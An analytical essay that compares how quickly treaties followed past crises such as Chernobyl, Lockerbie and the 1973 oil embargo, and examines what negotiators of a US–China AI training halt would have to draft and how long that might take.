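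The convention required a continuous radio watch on large passenger ships, places in boats or on rafts for everyone aboard, and regular inspections. It also set up an ice patrol in the North Atlantic. Each government would inspect its own ships and issue certificates that the others would accept. Shipowners would pay most of the cost, but their foreign competitors would face the same rules.

The convention was due to take effect in July 1915, but by then Europe was at war. Only Britain, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden ratified it, and Britain reserved the right to postpone enforcement until the fighting ended. UK Parliament's *Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* lists it as in force from 1 July 1915, while *History of life-saving appliances requirements*, from the UN's shipping agency, the IMO, records that the war prevented this. Either way, The Spectator (1929) reported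 that none of the ratifying states had enforced all the rules. Governments met to write a replacement in 1929, seventeen years after the *Titanic* sank.

### The oil embargo and the energy agreement

In October 1973, during a war with Israel, Arab oil producers cut output and stopped selling to the United States and several other countries. Thirteen months later, 16 oil-importing countries signed the Agreement on an International Energy Program. They founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) to run it. The IEA is unrelated to the nuclear IAEA.

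Some of them already had a plan for sharing oil. In 1972 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members were industrial market economies, had adopted rules for an emergency in Europe. After setting aside fuel for ocean shipping and aircraft, members would divide 90% of the available oil in proportion to their normal consumption, and a committee would allocate the rest. But starting the scheme required a unanimous decision. According to the IEA's own history, nobody formally proposed using it during the embargo because the members could not have reached one.

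The American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, suggested a new energy group in December 1973. Ministers met in Washington in February 1974, and a negotiating group worked in Brussels from early March until November. Its members made expensive promises to hold oil reserves equal to 60 days of imports, prepare plans for cutting consumption, and share oil in a shortage. The negotiators had learned from the failure of the OECD scheme, so they let the new agency's secretariat trigger sharing once a shortage reached a set level, subject to political safeguards.

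Agreement was easier because the signatories shared the same problem. Any of them might be short of oil in the next crisis, and the countries they were worried about were not part of the negotiations. They could also proceed without France, which refused to take part but abstained when the OECD voted to establish the agency. This fits Miettinen and Vanberg's finding that delay disappears when a group can leave out a member that demands too much.

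The agreement applied provisionally from the day of signature, 18 November 1974, and entered into force on 19 January 1976. The agency's governing board also adopted the whole programme as a decision on the day of signature, which bound members under the OECD's founding treaty. Japan relied on that decision and did not ratify the agreement separately. An organisation that can already bind its members may therefore save them years of waiting for parliaments to ratify a treaty.

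### Lockerbie and plastic explosives

On 21 December 1988 a bomb hidden in a radio-cassette player destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. The bomb contained Semtex, a plastic explosive that airport security could not easily detect. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, began work on a treaty that would require manufacturers to mark plastic explosives with a chemical that machines or dogs could detect.

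An ICAO subcommittee drafted a text in January 1990, the agency's legal committee revised it that spring, and a conference in Montreal adopted it on 1 March 1991, 26 months after the bombing (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives for the Purpose of Detection*, 2010). The three meetings took 46 days in total. Ten months passed between the finished draft and the conference, so ICAO's calendar accounts for much of the delay.

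The negotiators had several drafts to choose from. Tswanya, who attended the conference as an observer, describes in *Analysis of the Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives* (1991) early versions that would have created an international crime, with rules on prosecution and extradition. The United States proposed consultation and reporting procedures like those in disarmament treaties, and another delegation wanted inspections. Britain's draft, which became the basis of the treaty, covered only the manufacture and movement of unmarked explosives and a technical commission. Choosing the narrowest draft probably avoided a lot of argument.

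The treaty gave armed forces and police 15 years to use up, mark or destroy most of their unmarked stocks, and commercial owners three. Forty-one countries signed it on the first day. A British minister welcomed its "rapid completion" (Hansard), but it entered into force only in June 1998, nine and a half years after the bombing.

### Three crises without a treaty

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at **Three Mile Island** in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people left their homes. The United States tightened its own regulation, and American nuclear companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Other governments sent observers and reviewed their own emergency plans. In 1982 the IAEA began sending experts to review plants, but only when the host country asked.

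At the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, countries had no more duty to warn their neighbours of a nuclear accident than they did in 1986. Most governments did not treat this gap in international law as urgent until fallout reached them from Chernobyl. The gap is left out of a common explanation for why no treaty followed Three Mile Island, which is that the accident exposed only faults in American regulation that the United States could correct alone.

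The **Fukushima** accident of March 2011 was far more serious. An earthquake and tsunami led to three meltdowns at the Japanese plant, and more than 160,000 people fled. The notification and assistance conventions already existed, so governments turned to reactor safety. IAEA members endorsed a voluntary action plan that September.

In December 2013 Switzerland proposed adding a binding paragraph to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a 1994 treaty that had set out only broad principles. The paragraph, printed in the IAEA's *Diplomatic Conference to consider a Proposal by Switzerland to amend the Convention* (2015), would have required new plants to be designed and built to avoid releases that contaminate land for the long term. It added that the same objectives "shall also be applied to existing plants", which could have meant rebuilding parts of old reactors.

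Two-thirds of the parties present and voting agreed to hold a conference on the proposed amendment, and a working group met eight times to prepare for the conference. A two-thirds majority could also have adopted the amendment, according to elEconomista's *US Europeans row over postFukushima nuclear safety step*, but the parties chose to proceed by consensus. The conference's president, Rafael Grossi, warned that a split would leave the world with two sets of safety rules.

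*U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (Nasralla, 2015) reported that the United States and Russia opposed the amendment. Opponents argued that years of parliamentary approval would delay safety improvements, and American industry had already spent billions of dollars on them. The head of the Swiss nuclear regulator thought many countries feared the cost of refitting old plants. On 9 February 2015, almost four years after the accident, the parties adopted the non-binding Vienna Declaration instead. It repeats much of the Swiss proposal, but calls for improvements to existing plants only where these are "reasonably practicable or achievable". The parties also agreed to review one another's progress.

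**WannaCry** was malicious software that locked computers and demanded payment. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day, and British hospitals cancelled appointments and procedures. A researcher stopped WannaCry that evening by registering a web address. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* finds that the WannaCry attack led Britain to centralise its response to cyber emergencies but produced little international governance, because no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared procedure. The paper also credits WannaCry with clarifying that states should not attack critical infrastructure such as hospitals, but UN experts had already developed that norm by 2015.

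Incentives may also explain why no treaty followed. The attackers, whom governments later linked to North Korea, used a tool that the US National Security Agency had built and then lost control of. A treaty that dealt with the cause would have restricted how intelligence agencies collect software flaws, and the states with the best agencies had little reason to want that. They could also manage without a treaty because a fix was already available.

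### Three explanations

The oldest of three explanations comes from *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the American political scientist John Kingdon. He argued that governments make major changes when three things coincide: people recognise a problem, experts have a workable solution ready, and the politics are favourable. The opportunity is usually brief, and someone has to use it to present the solution as an answer to the problem. In 1963 the problem was fallout and the missile crisis, the solution was the American and British draft, and the politics shifted when Khrushchev changed his position.

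Kingdon developed the theory from interviews about health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s, so he could not have fitted its conditions to the treaties of 1986 and later. But the theory is about how one government chooses what to work on. A treaty needs several governments to take up the same issue at the same time, and then to agree.

The AI governance newsletter that credits the IAEA with saving years of talks after Chernobyl proposes five conditions for cooperation after a crisis: an institution that can convene states and draft quickly, clear evidence of what caused the harm, harm that crosses borders, political incentives that favour cooperation, and a solution that states can use at once. The list is based on Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone layer and COVID-19, which were chosen because they were discrete, well documented, often cited in debates about AI, and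 varied in how much cooperation followed. The outcomes were therefore known before the conditions were set, and the newsletter describes the result as a rough map, not a predictive model.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* names four factors:

- **Framing:** whether people see the event as a shared crisis or an isolated failure.
- **Authority:** whether someone whom others accept as legitimate can take decisions quickly.
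- **Pathways:** whether legal mandates, forums or emergency procedures already exist.
- **Incentives:** whether the main actors gain enough from reform to keep it going.

Chatham House drew these from desk research, interviews and three main cases: the financial crisis of 2007–08, WannaCry and COVID-19. It picked cases that differed in global impact and in the kind of response, and it too knew their outcomes. Its subject was also broader than treaties. The financial crisis, for example, led to new banking standards, known as Basel III, and a stronger international board of regulators, but the standards are not a treaty.

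All three explanations include a condition about politics or incentives. This condition is the hardest to test, because after a treaty succeeds it is easy to find reasons why governments wanted it. In November 1973, an observer might well have said that the politics did not favour a binding oil-sharing treaty, since European governments were not even using the plan they had. A year later, 16 countries signed one. The condition would be useful for forecasting only if observers could measure it before negotiations ended.

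The newsletter's condition about clear evidence is easier to check, and it fits the cases poorly. Negotiators agreed on the Montreal Protocol before scientists had established what caused the ozone hole. States adopted the plastic-explosives convention eight months before American and Scottish prosecutors charged anyone with the Lockerbie bombing. Those states did know what kind of explosive had destroyed the aircraft, so states may need to understand how the harm happened before they agree on a treaty, but not who was responsible. The Pandemic Agreement's negotiators spent their last months on technology transfer and vaccines, which counts against the newsletter's suggestion that the dispute over the origin of COVID-19 hindered cooperation.

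### The treaties compared

The table lists the main treaties that followed a shock, from fastest to slowest. It leaves out the 1963 hotline, which was barely a restraint, and Syria's accession to an existing treaty. The cost column is a rough judgement of what governments or their industries had to give up.

| Treaty | Shock to adopted text | Formal talks to agreed text | Shock to binding force | Text before the talks | States negotiating | Cost of duties | Verification | Existing institution |
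|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-accident conventions, 1986 | 5 months | 25 days | 6 and 10 months | Detailed guidelines | 62 | Low | None | IAEA |
| Test ban, 1963 | 9 months | 10 days | 11 months | Nearly complete draft | 3 | Medium | Each party's own instruments | None in the final talks |
| Energy agreement, 1974 | 13 months | 8 months | 13 months provisionally, 27 formally | European oil-sharing rules | 17, of which 16 signed | High | Data reported to a secretariat | OECD |
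| Safety at sea, 1914 | 21 months | 10 weeks | Never fully enforced | British expert reports | 13 | Medium | National inspections | None |
| Plastic explosives, 1991 | 26 months | 14 months | 9½ years | None | 41 signed on the first day | Low to medium | Reports to ICAO | ICAO |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 28 months | 9½ months | 3 years 7 months | Draft without agreed limits | 25 at the first session | Medium | National data | UNEP |
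| Health-regulation amendments, 2024 | 4 years 4 months | 2 years from mandate | 5 years 8 months | Treaty already in force | Over 190 | Low to medium | Reports to WHO | WHO |
| Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | 5 years 4 months, without annex | 3½ years from mandate | Not yet | None | Over 190 | High | Not settled | WHO |

No single factor in the table explains how long states took to agree on a text after a shock. The two slowest negotiations involved the most states, but 62 states finished the Chernobyl conventions faster than three finished the test ban. The least demanding duties were agreed fastest and some of the most demanding took longest, but the energy agreement was third fastest despite its demanding duties. Six of the eight negotiations had an existing institution, and those six include both the fastest and the slowest.

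The length of the formal talks is more clearly related to how much text existed beforehand. Negotiators who began with a nearly complete draft, detailed guidelines or expert reports took between ten days and ten weeks. Those with partial rules, or a draft that lacked its central limits, took eight to ten months. Those with nothing took 14 months or more. The exception is the health regulations, which took two years even though negotiators started from a treaty in force.

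Part of this pattern comes from how people date the talks. Governments often call a conference only once they have a draft, so the drafting happens before the official start. Counting the plastic explosives talks from the start of the Montreal conference would shorten them from 14 months to less than three weeks, but the total time from the shock would still be 26 months.

Governments can also do preparatory work between a crisis and the talks. Experts prepared much of the material after the *Titanic* disaster, but the talks didn't begin until eighteen months after the ship sank.

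### Comparing cases in pairs

Chernobyl and Fukushima were both major nuclear accidents, and governments responded to both through the IAEA. States adopted two conventions five months after Chernobyl, but almost four years after Fukushima they could not agree on a two-sentence amendment. Because the IAEA existed in both cases, its existence cannot explain the difference.

States may have agreed more readily after Chernobyl than after Fukushima because sending a warning is much cheaper than refitting a reactor. But Chernobyl also spread fallout across much of Europe, whereas the worst contamination from Fukushima was in Japan. And by 2011 states had already adopted the easy measures.

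The eight-year wait for general rules on reactor safety after Chernobyl is better evidence that cost matters, because the accident, the fallout and the institution were the same as for the two quick conventions.

No treaty followed Three Mile Island in 1979, although the IAEA already existed and a duty to warn neighbours would have burdened states no more than it did in 1986, after Chernobyl. An existing institution and a light obligation were therefore not enough. Chernobyl's fallout crossed borders, but experts had also written the guidelines by then. Since the guidelines had not led to a treaty by themselves, the fallout was probably necessary. It is not known how long the negotiations would have taken without the guidelines.

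Airliner bombings also drew different responses, and the death toll clearly did not decide which ones led to international measures. A bomb destroyed an Air India flight off Ireland in 1985, killing 329 people, more than the 270 who died at Lockerbie. Tswanya reports that India's delegate to the 1991 conference regretted that tangible international measures had come only after Lockerbie. Cuba's delegate made a similar complaint about the earlier bombing of a Cuban airliner. ICAO existed throughout, so the lack of an international body does not explain the difference either.

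One possible reason is that Lockerbie struck the United States and Britain, which had more influence. Britain also had a useful partner in Czechoslovakia, which made Semtex. But investigators had firmly identified a plastic explosive at Lockerbie, which made the remedy more obvious than after the Air India bombing.

The energy agreement and the Pandemic Agreement are perhaps the most instructive pair to compare. Both ask governments to share something scarce in an emergency, oil in one case and vaccines in the other. The energy agreement took 13 months, while the Pandemic Agreement is still incomplete after more than six years. A duty to share is easier to accept when a country might end up either giving or receiving. Oil importers were in that position because they could not be sure who would be short next time. In a pandemic, governments already know which countries make vaccines and which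 will need them. However, the pandemic talks also had more than ten times as many participants and no equivalent of the OECD's earlier rules.

The *Titanic* case weakens the argument that no treaty followed WannaCry because there was no institution to organise one. No international body was responsible for passenger ships in 1912, yet Britain organised a conference and 13 countries agreed. One willing government can do much of an institution's work if the others accept it as host and want an agreement. It is not clear that the leading cyber powers met these conditions after WannaCry.

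### Which factors cannot be separated

The table lists six possible explanations for speed: prior text, the number of states, the burden of the duties, verification, an existing institution and the shock itself. Even if each were a simple yes or no, they could combine in 64 ways. The eight treaties and three crises without a treaty can cover at most 11 of those combinations, and some of these cases are not independent. The two WHO negotiations, for instance, involved the same governments after the same pandemic.

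The effects of prior text and existing institutions are especially hard to separate, because institutions such as the IAEA, UNEP and the OECD produce much of the text. An institution may save time mainly by giving officials a reason to draft before the need is urgent. Governments can also prepare a text themselves, as they did for the test ban, but that text was written by two close allies.

Treaties that require states to give up more also tend to need more verification. States rarely demand inspections to check whether a neighbour has sent a weather forecast, but they do when cheating could give a rival an advantage. A demanding treaty might therefore progress slowly because of what it prohibits, the checks it needs, or both. The 1963 negotiators banned some nuclear tests but left out those that needed inspectors, and they finished in ten days.

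In these cases, the number of states is hard to separate from how much their interests differ. The energy agreement had a small membership with similar interests, while the Pandemic Agreement has a large membership with opposing ones. No case in the table combines a large group with closely matching interests and expensive duties. Nor does any case involve a few military rivals accepting burdensome limits and intrusive inspections without a prepared text, which is the combination closest to a halt agreed between the United States and China.

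## What negotiators of an AI halt would have to write without a prepared text

A halt agreed between the United States and China would need clauses on at least six subjects: which training to ban, which chips and sites governments must declare, who inspects them, what happens after a violation, who pays, and how the halt ends.

Outside researchers have drafted answers to most of these. The most detailed text is the November 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which has fifteen articles with commentary. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* shares much of its wording but would give control to a larger group of countries. It accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which they argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. In *International Agreements to Limit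 Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes a limit on training and considers how it should end.

### Which training to ban

Scher and colleagues would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and set a lower limit, 10^23 FLOP, on further training of existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP and had released many of them publicly. Governments could not stop people from using the released models, but they might stop people from greatly improving them.

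The clause on further training shows how much a short definition can leave open. It bans any single run above 10^23 FLOP, but it is unclear from the definitions whether ten runs just below that limit, all on the same model, count as one run of almost 10^24. Counting them separately would let a company keep improving its model indefinitely, while counting them together would require somebody to keep a record of every run on every copy of a public model.

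Negotiators would probably argue longer about the numbers, because any limit helps some countries more than others. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead in AI among the drawbacks of their plan. Chinese negotiators could object that the plan would preserve that lead, since companies would keep their existing models and the best of those might be American. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead.

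Better algorithms would also keep weakening a fixed limit on compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. They would therefore restrict some AI research as well, and negotiators would have to define which research. Scher and colleagues' definition covers research that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* covers any improvement in the methods behind frontier models that makes AI more capable or more efficient. A university group that found a way to train such models slightly faster and at lower cost would clearly break the broader rule, but perhaps not the narrower one.

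Negotiators could leave research out of the text, but they would then have to lower the compute limit often. They might also have to restrict the use of existing models for AI research. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that running the models that existed then would not obviously do much to advance superintelligence, but models have improved a great deal since.

### Which chips and sites to declare

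Under both drafts, each government would have 120 days from entry into force to register every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. Scher and colleagues chose this threshold to fit their training limits. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach 10^24, where the ban begins.

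Governments would find it hard to check one another's registers. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that sites with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. A higher threshold would be easier to verify but would leave more room for hidden training.

Armed forces and intelligence agencies also own large clusters. The draft would give foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites and rely more on automated monitoring there, but it doesn't say which sites qualify. Each government would want more exceptions for its own sites than for its rival's.

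Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China claims the island and would object to wording that treated it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear material, in which the IAEA inspects Taiwanese facilities through an agreement with Taiwan and the United States, although Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That precedent would help, but China and the United States would still have to agree on the new wording.

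### Who inspects

Scher and colleagues propose that on-site American and Chinese inspectors approve in writing every training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The developer would first have to report all its training code and data. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* argues that China cannot accept outside access to confidential training processes and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also argues that the United States has no incentive to limit its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home.

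The MIRI draft requires "approval by consensus of the Executive Council" for surprise visits to suspicious sites. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own territory. The Soviet Union demanded much the same power in the test ban talks, and the United States refused. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would let a majority of a 15-member council order a visit and give no country a veto. Washington and Beijing might both find that unacceptable.

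Both drafts cap these visits at 20 a year in any one country, the same number the United States usually demanded in the test ban talks. The inspected country would have to grant access within 24 hours but could reject individual inspectors. Scher and colleagues also expect the United States and China to watch each other with satellites and spies, and would protect whistleblowers who report violations.

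### What follows a violation

If someone tried to build superintelligence, the drafts would let countries respond with sanctions, cyberattacks, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. Other parties would promise not to treat such "Protective Actions" as provocative. China would therefore agree in advance not to retaliate if the United States bombed a Chinese data centre on credible evidence of cheating, and the United States would promise China the same.

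Government lawyers would immediately ask who decides whether the evidence is credible. Under the MIRI draft, the attacking country decides, and the council reviews the attack afterwards. The council acts by consensus, so an attacker with a seat on it could apparently block any finding against itself.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a treaty could leave the consequences of cheating unstated, as similar agreements often do. They spell them out because they think clear consequences deter cheating. Negotiators in a hurry would probably omit the clause. The 1963 test ban has no penalties, and a party that suspected cheating could only complain or withdraw.

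### Who bears the cost

Under the MIRI draft, the council's members would pay for the inspection system, "with the assessment scale determined by the Executive Council". So at first the United States and China would pay for everything, in shares they would still have to agree on. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would instead charge every party on a scale based on the one the United Nations uses for its budget.

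Inspectors would cost little compared with the investments a halt would affect. Scher and colleagues point out that the US constitution would require the government to pay compensation if it took private chips. They also suggest that governments could buy chips from willing owners. Neither draft has an article on how countries would share the wider losses to AI companies and their investors.

Countries without frontier developers would have their own demands. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026, participants proposed shared regional pools of chips that would give every country some computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The MIRI draft would allow only parties to the treaty to own large clusters, which gives countries a reason to join. But it would also let the United States and China cap the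 world's production of AI chips, and smaller countries might want a guaranteed share of the chips before accepting this.

### How the halt ends

Both drafts have unlimited duration but would let a party withdraw if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. Negotiators could copy that clause from the formula that Harriman and Gromyko settled on in 1963, but they would have to write the conditions attached to it themselves. The withdrawing country would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters. Few governments would agree to give up their AI industry in order to leave, and Scher and colleagues say they could not readily find a precedent for such strict terms.

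The drafts are vaguer about how the halt would end once it had succeeded. Scher and colleagues mention possible conditions, such as a multi-year record of solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), but leave the details open. Finke examined existing agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate and ozone, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty.

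Finke proposes that the agreement last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the compute limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties had not accepted any conditions by the end, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse. Finke adapts the idea from the Vienna Convention on ozone, whose negotiators postponed the limits. Finke would instead impose limits at once and postpone the rules for relaxing them.

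This could shorten the first negotiation considerably, and Bearce and colleagues' finding about end dates suggests the same. But a government that wanted the halt to end could reject every proposed condition and refuse an extension. Finke also warns that developers who expected the halt to expire could spend its last months preparing for a burst of training.

Supporters of a halt disagree about how much notice a country should give before withdrawing. Finke recommends four months. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took about that long, so parties would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement started building one. Scher and colleagues want a year, because they are more worried about a member leaving to build superintelligence itself.

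| Question | Scher and colleagues | *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on new training | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | Assumes a compute limit |
| Approval of runs from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Written consent of American and Chinese inspectors | A new agency, whose silence for 30 days counts as consent | Not covered |
| Who orders surprise inspections | The United States and China together | Majority of a 15-member council | Not covered |
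| Who pays for inspection | Council members, in undecided shares | All parties, on a scale based on the UN's | Not covered |
| Duration | Unlimited | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible extension |
| Notice of withdrawal | 12 months | 12 months | 4 months |

### What outside drafts lack

These drafts could save negotiators some work, because the unit for comparing chips, the contents of the register and the list of monitoring methods are usable starting points. Other parts are placeholders. Scher and colleagues leave later annexes to define AI chips precisely, explain how inspectors would monitor training runs and chip factories, and set out how to certify that chips have been destroyed. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* makes the end of military action depend on verification by "AIAI", a body it never defines, though a government legal office would quickly catch that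 mistake.

Even with the gaps filled, the drafts would lack a government's authority. When the United States and Britain presented their test ban draft in 1962, the two governments had already agreed on it and the Defense Department had seen it. An American halt text would need clearance from the military, the intelligence agencies and the officials responsible for trade. They would probably argue about secret data centres long before Chinese negotiators saw the text, and outside drafters cannot settle that argument for them.

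A government's draft is also an offer. Khrushchev could accept most of the 1962 text a year after Kuznetsov had rejected it, because the Western governments still supported it. The United States would not be committed to any article of the MIRI draft, even if China accepted them all.

### Two negotiations on AI

Governments have completed one broad treaty on AI. A committee of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, first spent two years examining whether a treaty was feasible and what it might contain. A second committee began negotiating the treaty in April 2022 and agreed on a text in March 2024, which the organisation adopted that May. The United States, Canada and Japan took part in the negotiations, but China did not.

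The convention requires states to make sure that public authorities use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It gives states much more freedom in how they deal with private companies. It excludes national defence and lets states exempt activities that protect national security. States must consider whether particular uses call for a moratorium or a ban, but they do not have to impose one. The convention sets no limit on training and provides for no inspections, and states report on their own compliance.

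The negotiators faced no emergency, so their two years don't predict how long talks would take in a crisis. But they avoided most of the subjects a halt text would have to cover, and most of the governments involved were allies.

The talks on **autonomous weapons**, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, have gone on much longer. States began discussing them in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and works by consensus, and they still have no agreed legal definition. In 2018 China suggested a definition that covered only weapons that nobody could stop once they had started and that could learn to exceed human expectations. Banning those would restrict armed forces very little, because few commanders want a weapon they can't stop. A broad definition could include air defence systems that navies have used for decades.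 The choice of definition therefore determines who has to give something up, and the same would be true of how a halt text defined "training run".

The parties met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do next. Before the meeting, *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026) reported that they would discuss material that "could form the basis" of a future agreement. Halfway through the meeting, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* (Stop Killer Robots) counted 98 supporters of a binding text. But the parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate one, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).

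The last session of the UN talks on autonomous weapons ran until almost five in the morning, according to a summary of the Guardian's reporting in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Delegates settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" a text that may create no legal obligations. That summary blames Russia for the outcome, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both Russia and the United States.

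A halt that began with two governments would not need the consent of 128, and a disaster might change minds that twelve years of meetings have not. But these talks had preparatory material, a standing forum and majority support, and still produced no mandate when major military powers objected.

### Drafting in advance or leaving the terms to bargaining

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* recommends "off-the-shelf" treaty texts that governments could use when a crisis left little time for drafting. States would agree beforehand on the main obligations, the technical and political language and, in general terms, how to handle compliance. The texts would be modular, so governments could choose the parts that suited the crisis. Existing bodies would handle enforcement where possible.

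Chatham House's example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) to the Montreal Protocol. HFCs, which companies had adopted to replace CFCs, do not destroy ozone but do warm the climate. An American-led draft was ready years before governments were willing to adopt it, which made agreement faster once they were. But drafts alone did not produce agreement, which came seven years after governments first proposed HFC amendments in 2009. Governments were also amending a successful treaty that had a fund and a working reporting system, neither of which an AI halt would have.

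The opposing argument is that states find the terms of a treaty by bargaining. In trade talks, each government arrives with industries to protect and does not know what the other will concede until they exchange offers. A detailed plan that one side writes alone may just give the other side something to reject. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, with penalties that no country could veto. The Soviet Union replied with a plan to ban and destroy the weapons first. Both governments said they wanted to prevent atomic war, but they agreed on neither plan. On this view, leaders should first agree on the aim of a halt and leave the details to the talks.

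For that reason a draft is not enough, but having one can still help. The pandemic negotiators agreed in principle on the need for a treaty in 2021, then spent more than a year without a full text to negotiate. A draft can also leave room for bargaining. The 1985 draft on CFCs contained two rival versions of its central article, so governments could settle the routine articles before choosing between the two versions.

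A more serious weakness of Chatham House's proposal is that it would let drafters defer "complex questions of enforcement, burden-sharing and sovereignty" until governments came to approve the text. Drafting would be easier in calm conditions, but those questions kept the test ban talks going for years and have delayed the Pandemic Agreement. For a halt, governments would save more time by working through the inspection clauses in advance, even if they left the compute limit blank. Agreeing on access to a rival's data centres takes much longer than changing a number, which leaders can do in an evening if they want to.

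### Official preparation at the end of 2026

On 23 November 2026, at the summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. They could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify the risks of frontier systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

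A framework like that could help a later halt by providing the agreed tests and the reporting body that inspectors would need. But governments have not written it yet, and the proposed starting points do not include a limit on training.

Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The United States and China did not. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (The Next Web, 2026), the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

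The American government has worked mainly with companies. In September President Trump and technology executives signed a voluntary accord, which The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as focused mainly on self-regulation. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Those auditors may learn things about checking a developer's work that treaty inspectors would need to know. But they will work under arrangements between American companies and their own government that do not include China.

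## How long an unprepared AI halt negotiation would take

No government has tabled a text for an AI halt, so any estimate of how long agreement would take has to be based on other treaties. Oliver Guest, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, made perhaps the most detailed estimate, in 2023. Guest estimated that the United States and China would take about four years (with a 90% interval of two to eight) to sign an agreement on AI training once alarm about extreme risks was widespread enough to make drastic measures politically possible.

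The agreement Guest had in mind is a little narrower than a halt. It would ban training runs that seemed likely, based on signs such as their size, to produce powerful AI with goals its developers did not intend. Monitoring devices on chips, inspections and new institutions would check compliance.

### The five reference classes

Guest started from five reference classes (sets of past cases used to estimate how a new case will go) and gave each a weight.

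| Reference class | Weight | Mean, years | Weight × mean | Interval timed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow | 10% | 3.4 | 0.34 | Formal talks to signature |
| First agreements on main categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 | 0.78 | Formal talks to signature |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements of richer countries | 20% | 9.4 | 1.88 | Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty to entry into force |
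| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 | 0.58 | First written proposal to signature |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 | 0.96 | First written proposal to signature |
| Weighted average | 100% | | 4.54 | |

The average of 4.5 years depends heavily on the safeguards agreements, under which countries without nuclear weapons let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. Their clock starts when a country joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty and stops when its safeguards agreement takes effect. It therefore includes ratification and any years in which nobody was negotiating. Without that class, the remaining weights add up to 80%, and the average becomes:

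(0.34 + 0.78 + 0.58 + 0.96) / 0.8 = 3.3 years

Guest's choice of weights matters much less. Weighting every class equally gives 4.6 years with the safeguards agreements and just under 3.4 without them.

There is some reason to keep the safeguards agreements, because they are the only class that consists entirely of inspection arrangements, and inspection would probably be the hardest part of a halt. But most of the countries were in no hurry, so 9.4 years is a poor guide to how quickly frightened governments would negotiate.

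The five classes also overlap. The last is a subset of the fourth, and the first American–Soviet limits on strategic weapons, agreed in 1972, appear in both of the first two. Guest acknowledged this overlap. Like most such averages, these leave out talks that failed.

### From 4.5 years to four

Guest then adjusted the average for how AI might be different. The largest adjustment was for urgency, since leaders who feared a catastrophe would want to finish quickly. Guest also expected better technology to help, such as language models that could find compromises, and shortened the estimate a little for work that researchers might do in advance. Guest lengthened it slightly because AI is harder to verify than many weapons and because international agreements seem to have become rarer since the Cold War.

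Fear could also slow the talks, because governments might delay committing while they learned which safety measures worked best. Guest's forecast starts from the alarm, so it includes some months before formal talks open.

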